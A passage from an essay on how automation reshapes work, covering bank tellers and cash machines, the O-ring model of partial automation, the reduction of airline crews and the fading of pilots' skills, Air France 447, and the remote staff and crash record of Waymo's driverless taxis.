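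Bessen's count shows that machines seldom take over every task in an occupation, and people often cite it as reassurance. But it is a poor measure of how many people lose their jobs to machines, because an occupation stays off the list if even one worker remains. Telephone operators are not on it, although the cutovers had removed most of the entry-level jobs in city after city.

Bessen also uses the record to argue against forecasts of mass automation. In 2013 the researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen pointed out that three years later none of the 37 had been fully automated. He allowed that economic or technical obstacles might explain this, rather than a mistaken judgement about the machines. The history of the telephone suggests that such obstacles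 can last for decades, and switchboard work had not been fully automated three years after Strowger's invention either.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The cash machine took over the task people most associated with bank tellers. Banks installed the machines widely in the late 1990s and early 2000s, yet Bessen found that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers in the United States grew by 2.0% a year from 2000, while the whole workforce grew by about 0.6% a year. By 2013, when his data end, the number of tellers had grown by nearly 30%.

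His explanation is that the machines reduced the labour each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. As in the cotton mills, this growth more than made up for the labour saved.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bessen (2015) wrote that tellers' work also changed, with handling cash becoming less important and marketing and dealing with people becoming more valuable. A teller's skill at counting notes quickly therefore mattered less, even if the job was safe.

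The growth rate probably makes the cash machine's effect on jobs look somewhat better than it was. Bessen notes that total bank employment fell through the 1990s after a crisis among savings banks, so a count that starts in 2000 includes some recovery from that slump. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine was simply replacing tellers.

That growth did not last. US employment statistics show that the number of tellers has since fallen over a long period, as customers moved their banking to computers and then to phones. The cash machine had taken over one task in a branch that people still visited for other reasons, but online banking gave them fewer reasons to visit. Making branches cheaper to run creates jobs for tellers only while customers want more branches, and a bank whose customers pay bills and deposit cheques by phone has little reason to open another.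 As with the dial telephone, the customer took over part of the work and the machine did the rest. A researcher whose study of tellers ended in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that automation had been good for them, but that finding would have been a poor reason to enter the trade that year.

### When quality multiplies

The teller's good years fit a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Thousands of other parts had worked, but one bad seal was enough to make them worthless. In Kremer's model the value of a product is

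value = V × q1 × q2 × … × qn

V is the value of a perfect product, and each q measures how well someone did one of the tasks, as the share of that value it preserves. If any task goes completely wrong, its q is zero and the product is worth nothing. In this formula, improving any task adds value, and adds more the better the other tasks are done, whereas in the bottleneck formula a faster cutter was no use to a workshop that was waiting for its assembler.

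In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

Suppose a worker makes lenses that would sell for $1,000 if they were perfect. Each lens needs grinding, polishing and mounting, and the worker has six hours to do all three. Two hours on a task gives a quality of 0.70, three hours 0.80 and six hours 0.95. The firm then acquires a machine that costs almost nothing to run and achieves a quality of 0.90 on any task it can do.

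| Tasks done by the machine | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the lens | Value of one more point (0.01) of quality in a remaining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $343 | $4.90 |
| Grinding | 3 | $576 | $7.20 |
| Grinding and polishing | 6 | $769.50 | $8.10 |
| All three | none left | $729 | none left |

When the machine takes over grinding, the value of a lens rises by $233. Only $98 of this comes from better grinding, and the other $135 comes from the extra hour the worker can now give to both polishing and mounting. Even a machine that grinds worse than the worker can therefore be useful. At a quality of 0.60, it would raise the value of the lens from $343 to $384. If that machine also took over polishing, the value would drop back to $342. Whether a task is worth automating therefore depends on which others the firm has already automated. Gans and Goldfarb show that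 a firm may need to automate several at once, much as AT&T did, to gain anything.

With the good machine, each step up to the third row makes careful work on the remaining tasks more valuable. As long as the machine cannot mount a lens, every lens still requires the worker, who is in a good position to ask for higher pay. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that partial automation may raise labour income. They also criticise the usual indices of exposure to automation, which in effect average the risk over a job's tasks. On such an index, the lens maker's job would count as two-thirds automated at the point where the lens is worth more than twice what it was before.

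Engineers then adapt the machine to mount lenses as well, at the same quality of 0.90. The worker is still better at mounting, so a lens is worth $769.50 if the worker mounts it and $729 if the machine does. The firm would now lose only $40.50 by doing without the worker. If six hours of labour cost more than that, the worker is economically redundant, but the worker does not become technically redundant until the machine reaches a quality of 0.95.

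Tellers gained from a partial automation of this kind until customers needed the branch less, and programmers who check the output of coding agents now have a similar stake in the tasks that the agents leave to them. At local switchboards, the machine took over all of the young women's tasks. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post on the paper, takes the results as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. The results support that view only while some task still needs a person. Even then, workers may see little of the gain if almost anyone could do the tasks they have left, as with the inventory clerks left with counting and stocking. When the lens maker's last task is automated, the firm's loss from doing without the lens maker drops from $769.50 to $40.50 in one step, although the lens maker is no less skilled and nothing in the rows above indicates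 that the drop is coming.

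## Airline crews and skills kept for emergencies

Around 1950, a long-haul airliner had two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator on its flight deck. Airlines have since eliminated the last three jobs, and the two pilots spend most of a flight supervising automatic systems. Airlines still pay them partly for skills they need only in rare emergencies, but automation takes away most of the practice that used to keep those skills fresh.

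### From five people to two

The radio operator was usually the first crew member airlines dropped. Early long-distance radio carried Morse code, which took training to send and read, but once voice radio worked reliably over oceans, pilots could talk to controllers themselves. The navigator measured the height of the sun and stars with a sextant and worked out the aircraft's position from tables. From about 1970, inertial navigation systems took over this work, using gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure every turn and change of speed and adding these up from a known starting point. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe how a crew now enters the whole route in advance, and the flight management computer then works out distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft and directs it to each point in turn.

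The flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Automatic controls took over much of that work, and a central alerting system now monitors the equipment, identifies many kinds of failure and recommends what to do.

Unions fought hard to keep the flight engineer. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in February 1968. The aircraft was designed for two pilots, but according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United had to fly it with a crew of three until 1981.

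The dispute over crew size intensified in August 1980, when the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association objected. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, President Reagan appointed three experts to settle the matter within 120 days, under an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout. The experts held ten days of hearings and flew as observers with two- and three-person crews. The union told them that a third person relieved the pilots when the workload was heavy, watched for other aircraft and could cover for a pilot who fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left so little for a third person to do that he would be bored and might distract the others.

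McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) sided with the manufacturers in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. They concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that the same was potentially true of the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310, and that safety did not justify a third crew member. Two-pilot jets had been in American service since the mid-1960s and made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures in 1980, a year with no fatal accidents in more than four million flights. This record is good evidence that two pilots were safe enough, but it can't show that a third crew member added nothing, because aircraft with three had no fatal accidents that year either. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

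The number of two-crew jets in airline service had already grown from 39 in 1965 to 2,457 at the end of 1983 (Flight Safety Foundation, 1989).

### The proposal to fly with one

Aircraft manufacturers now want to reduce the crew again. In what they call extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, so long flights would need fewer pilots. Single-pilot operations would go further and might leave one pilot for the entire flight. European rules require two pilots on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. The technology has advanced considerably, though, and the magazine FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots held their hands just over the controls.

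The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether one pilot could fly the cruise phase as safely as two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

Most of their objections concern what one pilot does for the other. In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that could detect this as dependably as another pilot could, especially when the incapacity was only partial. A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one of the project's simulator tests, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the choice only after the other pilot came back. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, but a sudden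 loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. A lone pilot may also need to leave the controls to use the toilet, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average and the tests assumed shifts of two and a half hours.

This verdict is weaker than a finding that flying alone is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems. One of the simulator experiments, in which few pilots took part, also found no effect of recent sleep on how crews performed after an interrupted rest. But the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to remove the pilot, and in the summer of 2025 EASA paused its work on new rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency first wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide several automatic safety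 backups. AFM's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research in the meantime. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from single-pilot flights unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' hours.

Much of the second pilot's value comes from the first being human and able to faint, fall asleep or choose the wrong airport. An aircraft that could handle any emergency by itself would need neither pilot. Airlines could conceivably go from two pilots to none one day without flying for long with just one.

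### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the difficulty with keeping people for emergencies. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong.

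Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or their own handling is clumsy. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no time for this. Operators tend to have to take over when conditions are unusual, so they need more skill than normal when they probably have less.

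People are also bad at monitoring displays where very little happens. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.

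Even an operator who never lost concentration could not check the decisions of a computer installed because it makes better decisions than a person. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day worked as well as they did because their operators had learned the job by hand, which the next generation would not have done. People now have similar worries about endoscopists who rely on AI to spot growths and programmers who learn their trade with it. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on simulators if that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need practice in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. She ended with the irony that the most successful automated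 systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

Bainbridge's argument applies when a failing machine cannot be stopped and there is just enough time for a person to help. An aircraft in flight is one of her examples. A plant that can shut itself down cheaply and safely does not need an expert on standby, and a failure that develops within seconds is too fast for anyone to respond to.

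### What airline pilots forget

Casner and colleagues tested how well sixteen working Boeing 747-400 airline pilots had kept their skills. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, they spent about five hours, including a break, flying arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with varying amounts of the automation switched off. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out instructions but did not point out mistakes. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots being tested whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

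The first three rows below show how the pilots controlled the aircraft by hand, using only their basic instruments. The other three show how they navigated without the flight management computer.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during the arrival | 1 in 48 attempts |
| Keep within 10 knots of the assigned speed during the arrival | 7 in 48 |
| Keep within 300 feet of the assigned altitude during the arrival | 5 in 48 |
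| Set the right course for the final approach | 4 in 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 in 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 in 16 |

The sixteen pilots' hand-eye control held up well, although only two of them said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. With the autopilot on, they still missed 4 of 48 speeds and 1 of 48 altitudes during the arrival, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. After an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with some automatic help, but only 2 of 32 when they flew on basic instruments alone.

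The pilots' ability to keep track of the flight had suffered, however, even though automation is supposed to free them to do this. Fifteen of the sixteen could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but the pilots made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what came next. Only one completed the exercise without a navigation error.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally alert the pilots. When every airspeed reading was false, fifteen of the sixteen pilots followed the readings until the stall warning shook the control column. Half of them set off that warning four or more times, and one set it off thirteen times.

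Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when flying entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots could maintain their navigation skills by actively following what the computer does. That is plausible, but a correlation among sixteen people cannot show whether mind-wandering weakens navigation skills or weaker navigators' minds wander more. Pilots who navigate poorly may find less to think about while the computer navigates.

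No one had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers either, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Better evidence of loss comes from an experiment published in 1971, in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their skill at handling the controls, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

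### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened next in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot who was flying, surprised and in turbulence, rolled the aircraft from side to side and pulled its nose up. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The one flying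 applied full power and kept pulling the nose up.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then became misleading, because below 60 knots the computers rejected the measurements that triggered it. It stopped in the worst part of the stall and started again when the pilot at the controls lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by pulling up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. The airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and controls had worked throughout.

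The investigators put more weight on skills the co-pilots had never acquired than on skills lost to the autopilot. One co-pilot may have lost some skill, since his logbook showed 368 hours of flying but only sixteen landings in six months. But neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had practised stalls only in a simulator at low altitude, where they knew the warning was coming. Both had also done an exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but they did not connect it with their situation. Bainbridge had expected such gaps in a generation that learned the job after automation.

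The aircraft's design contributed to the problem. The crew received no message that the speed readings disagreed, and guidance bars that reappeared at intervals on the display may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings had also often failed to apply the procedure, although they had kept control. The accident can therefore also support the case for more automation, since a computer designed to hold the aircraft's pitch and power steady for a minute might well have done better than the crew.

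In May 2026 an appeals court in Paris convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight AF447 and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). The ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal. The court held that the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) pointed out that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions. If the conviction stands, French law will have made the companies that build and operate an aircraft responsible for maintaining skills its pilots rarely use.

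### When a skill may lapse

The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. But practice takes time and money, and no organisation can rehearse everything. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, gives the example of military tasks that people may never perform for real in their careers.

In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn celestial navigation, the method of finding a position from the sun and stars. The skill no longer seemed necessary, because satellite navigation gave a ship's position to within metres, whereas a good sextant reading was accurate to a mile or two. By 2015 the academy had brought back a short course. Satellite navigation had improved since then, but the navy had become more worried that an enemy might jam the signals.

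A simple rule makes sense of both decisions. An organisation should keep a skill in practice if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the tool fails in a given year when someone needs it, L is the loss that a practised person would then prevent, and C is the yearly cost of practice.

In an invented example, a ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing its satellite position near dangerous waters, and running aground would cost $20 million. Without a position, the ship runs aground half the time if nobody can use a sextant and a tenth of the time if an officer is in practice. The skill therefore prevents an average loss of $8 million per failure, or $8,000 a year, so it is worth keeping if practice costs $3,000 a year. An independent backup that works nine times out of ten would reduce the skill's value to $800 a year, and the officer could then reasonably stop practicing. If jamming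 later made satellite loss ten times as likely, the value would return to $8,000 and the officer should resume practice.

L includes only what practice changes. Air France's exercise on unreliable airspeed had a cost, but it resembled the real emergency so little that it prevented nothing on Flight 447. The time available to relearn a skill also matters. A navy that sees a threat to its satellites coming can retrain its officers to navigate without them within months if it has kept the books and a few teachers, so it can let most officers lose the skill until then. The crew of Flight 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft stalled.

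The rule changes if people also need the skill to judge the tool while it is working. Then the organisation should keep it if

p × L + V > C

where V is the yearly value of the errors that a person catches in normal work because they still have the skill. Casner and colleagues note that when the flight computer works out where to begin a descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own. Say, again with invented numbers, that practice in such calculations costs an airline $4,000 per pilot per year and is worth $2,500 in emergencies. On that basis the airline should drop it. But if a pilot in practice also notices two wrong entries a year that would have cost $1,000 each, the total comes to $4,500 and the practice pays for itself.

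People need to use these skills even while the tool seems to work, because it can be wrong without appearing to have failed. One fault in the simulator study was an altimeter that lagged behind the true altitude. The five pilots who did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their assigned altitude. Similarly, a ship's officer would discover a false satellite signal only by taking star sights while the satellites still seemed to work.

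V shrinks as the tool makes fewer errors, and it disappears once the remaining errors are too small for the person to detect. An officer with a sextant accurate to a mile or two can catch a satellite position that is five miles off, but not one that is 300 metres off, even though an error of that size may be enough to put the ship on a reef.

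## Taxis without drivers

European rules still require two pilots on an airliner, but passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco can already hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs these cars. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

Besides driving, a taxi driver refuels the car, wipes the seats and talks to the police after a collision. Waymo has given these tasks to other people. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company lists mechanics, electricians who look after the chargers, staff who get cars ready for passengers, security guards, and professional drivers who test the technology. A special team responds to collisions, deals with police and passengers, and arranges towing. Pony.ai, a Chinese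 operator, also has ground and logistics staff, its chief executive said in KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*. The remote assistance agent, who may be thousands of miles away, has the job closest to the old driver's.

### Advising a car and driving it

When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with more than one way around it, its software sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the suggestion. In one case Waymo describes, the car held off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The exchange takes seconds, and the software usually resolves the situation before the agent replies. The agent then returns to the pool and may next help a different car, so nobody watches any one car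 for a whole trip.

Driving a car remotely is much harder, because the driver needs a constantly up-to-date picture. Waymo gives the typical delay as 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 22 feet while a picture goes to the Philippines and a command comes back. That delay hardly matters when an agent is giving advice about a blocked street, but it could be fatal if the agent had to brake for a child.

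Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff over the car. Tesla lets them drive it as a last resort, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they can go no faster than 10. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 agents had used it only in training.

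These agents mostly help cars finish trips that would otherwise end at the kerb. They respond too slowly to prevent collisions, and if the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over by itself. The number of trips they save is unknown. All seven companies that Markey's staff questioned refused to disclose how often people step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

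An agent can also make things worse. The same investigation cites a federal inquiry into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's did not in this case. The car might have done better without human help.

Agents' answers may also reduce the need for agents. Motional, another driverless-car company, says it can train its cars on the paths its staff have reviewed, so that the cars need less help in future. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to, but treats the numbers as a trade secret.

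### The crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or roughly 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

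Federal rules require Waymo to report its own crashes, but the human crash rate has to be estimated. Waymo starts with the crashes that police recorded in the counties it serves and the miles that passenger vehicles drove there, excluding freeways. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. Both adjustments are reasonable, but either can change the result. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 82% figure would be about 74%.

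Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, took another approach. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents involving Waymo and other operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. For nearly four fifths of the crashes that belonged in the study, the answer was no. Of the rest, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, and the researchers compared only these with the crashes that human drivers in the same areas had reported to police.

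| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes and means little. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 81% lower across the four areas, almost exactly the company's own figure. The match is partly luck, because the two methods give different results for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. The reduction there is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by theirs.

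Teoh and colleagues point out that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. They also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, since no other company publishes enough of it to compare. None of the crashes killed anyone, but we can conclude little from this, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles.

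A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with taxi drivers, the people driverless taxis replace. The human average includes drunk drivers, people who text at the wheel and eighteen-year-olds, and Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers alone. To match Waymo's cars, a taxi driver would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the human average. Some surely manage that, but taxi drivers as a group seem unlikely to. So on ordinary city streets, the driver is probably technically redundant as far as crashes go.

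Crash counts don't measure everything a driver does. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a Waymo car while it was moving. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles an hour and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. A driver would have moved the car, but the statistics record one injury crash, much as they would have with a driver at the wheel.

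### Off the freeway

Neither set of statistics has a human benchmark for freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because a software fault could make them drive into a closed freeway construction zone, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May.

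Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that, despite the fix, three more cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, where road crews and their equipment were at work. A Waymo car also tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only to California, but Waymo chose to suspend freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the company's second freeway pause of the year.

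Rides on city streets continued. Both the bar and the pause were still in force on 18 November, and the department says the bar will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo can still test on freeways as long as trained specialists are on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

Remote agents are a poor defence against this sort of mistake because they wait for a request, and a car does not request help with a closure that its software has not recognised. Bainbridge's warning about rare hard cases also matters more on a freeway, where a car cannot stop as safely as it can in a side street.

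Waymo's cars all run the same software, so one fault took the whole fleet off the freeway, although one good correction could put it back. By contrast, a cabbie who keeps driving through cones loses only his own licence, and other cabbies carry on working.

### Five cars, twenty cars or a hundred

Waymo regards its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some of those cars would have been parked or charging, so there were fewer cars on the road per agent. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride.

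The saving from each further increase in the ratio shrinks quickly. Suppose that a driver and a remote worker each cost $30 an hour and that a car completes two rides an hour. A driver then adds $15 to the cost of a ride. A remote worker who serves n cars adds

cost per ride = $30 / (2 × n)

Suppose also that the people who clean, charge and recover driverless cars cost $2 a ride, and that the driver of an ordinary taxi does this work himself.

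| Who operates the cars | Operators on duty for 1,000 cars | Operator's cost per ride | All human labour per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver in each car | 1,000 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| One remote worker for 5 cars | 200 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| One remote worker for 20 cars | 50 | $0.75 | $2.75 |
| One remote worker for 100 cars | 10 | $0.15 | $2.15 |

Removing the driver saves $10 a ride, even with one remote worker for every five cars. Going from 20 cars per remote worker to 100 saves another 60 cents, and eliminating the last ten remote workers would save only 15 cents more. By then nearly all the remaining labour is in the depot, so a company trying to cut costs further would do better to automate the cleaning.

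A high ratio of cars to remote workers also doesn't make the worker economically redundant. If she handles 20 requests an hour, each one costs the company $1.50. If sending a crew to rescue a stranded car costs $100, she pays for herself as long as she prevents one rescue in about every 67 requests. This is true whether the 20 requests come from five cars or from a hundred. As the software improves, each worker can look after more cars, so the company needs fewer workers unless the fleet grows as fast.

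The ratio of cars to remote staff depends on how often the cars need help and whether they all need it at once, so the company cannot simply choose it. Zoox, the robotaxi company that Amazon owns, says it will take cars out of service if its remote staff get too busy. At such times, one more staff member would allow several more cars to run.

Governments can set the ratio too. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). In the example above, that rule would add $5 to every ride. China has since loosened it, which is unsurprising because the rule gets more expensive to keep as the cars improve.

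The remote jobs replace only a small part of the driving work. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would take 5,000 drivers, each giving two rides an hour for 40 hours a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people working the same hours. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure how many drivers have lost work, because Waymo says it creates hundreds of other jobs in each city, and some of its passengers would otherwise have walked or driven themselves.

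The pay of those who still drive will depend on how cheap and plentiful driverless cars become. Gasgoo's *Has the Robotaxi Math Finally Been Solved?* (2026) reports that on 22 March 2026, Pony.ai's newest cars in Shenzhen each brought in a record 394 yuan from 25 rides. That was at least as much as local ride-hailing drivers earn in a day. This suggests that a car can now match a driver's daily earnings, but the figure comes from a record day, and the comparison doesn't show that any driver's income has fallen.

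Drivers could therefore face the same kind of limit on their pay as the hand-loom weavers did. That limit would take effect once there are enough driverless cars to serve everyone who wants a ride, even at the busiest times.

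## Chess players and chess engines

Chess players kept working alongside engines for years after the engines could beat them, and for a while the human did improve the engine's play. Chess offers unusually clear evidence of how such a partnership begins and ends, because every game has a result and players record every move.

Most players fell behind computers long before the world champion did. Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov, a former champion, judged computers to be better than all but the top 5% of people by 1977. The best players stayed ahead for another twenty years. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that in 1985 he played 32 chess computers at the same time and won every game. In 1997 he lost a six-game match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million possible moves a second.

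In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a PC in a match of what Kasparov called Advanced Chess. The match ended 3–3, though a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov found that creativity mattered even more when the computer checked for blunders, but he lost his advantage in calculation because Topalov's computer calculated as well as his. Six fast games are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the worry that a tool that helps an expert may help the expert's rivals more.

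### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess hosted the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments, in which entrants could use any help they liked. Players call a team of a person and an engine (a chess-playing program) a centaur. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above them, a gap at which the weaker player has almost no chance unaided. Cramton and Stephen won the final 2½ to 1½ against a Russian grandmaster, who had a strong colleague and his own computers to help him.

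The amateurs described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of the work before the game. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of games on the site, and in the decisive game he used an idea he had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. By the sixteenth move the pair had gained two minutes on their clock, while their opponent had used several.

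During play, the players usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man explored different lines, and then they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge, so they could decide which to trust. At one point almost every engine recommended advancing a pawn. They moved the queen instead, because their opponent would then have to move his own queen to a worse square before he could advance his pawns in the centre.

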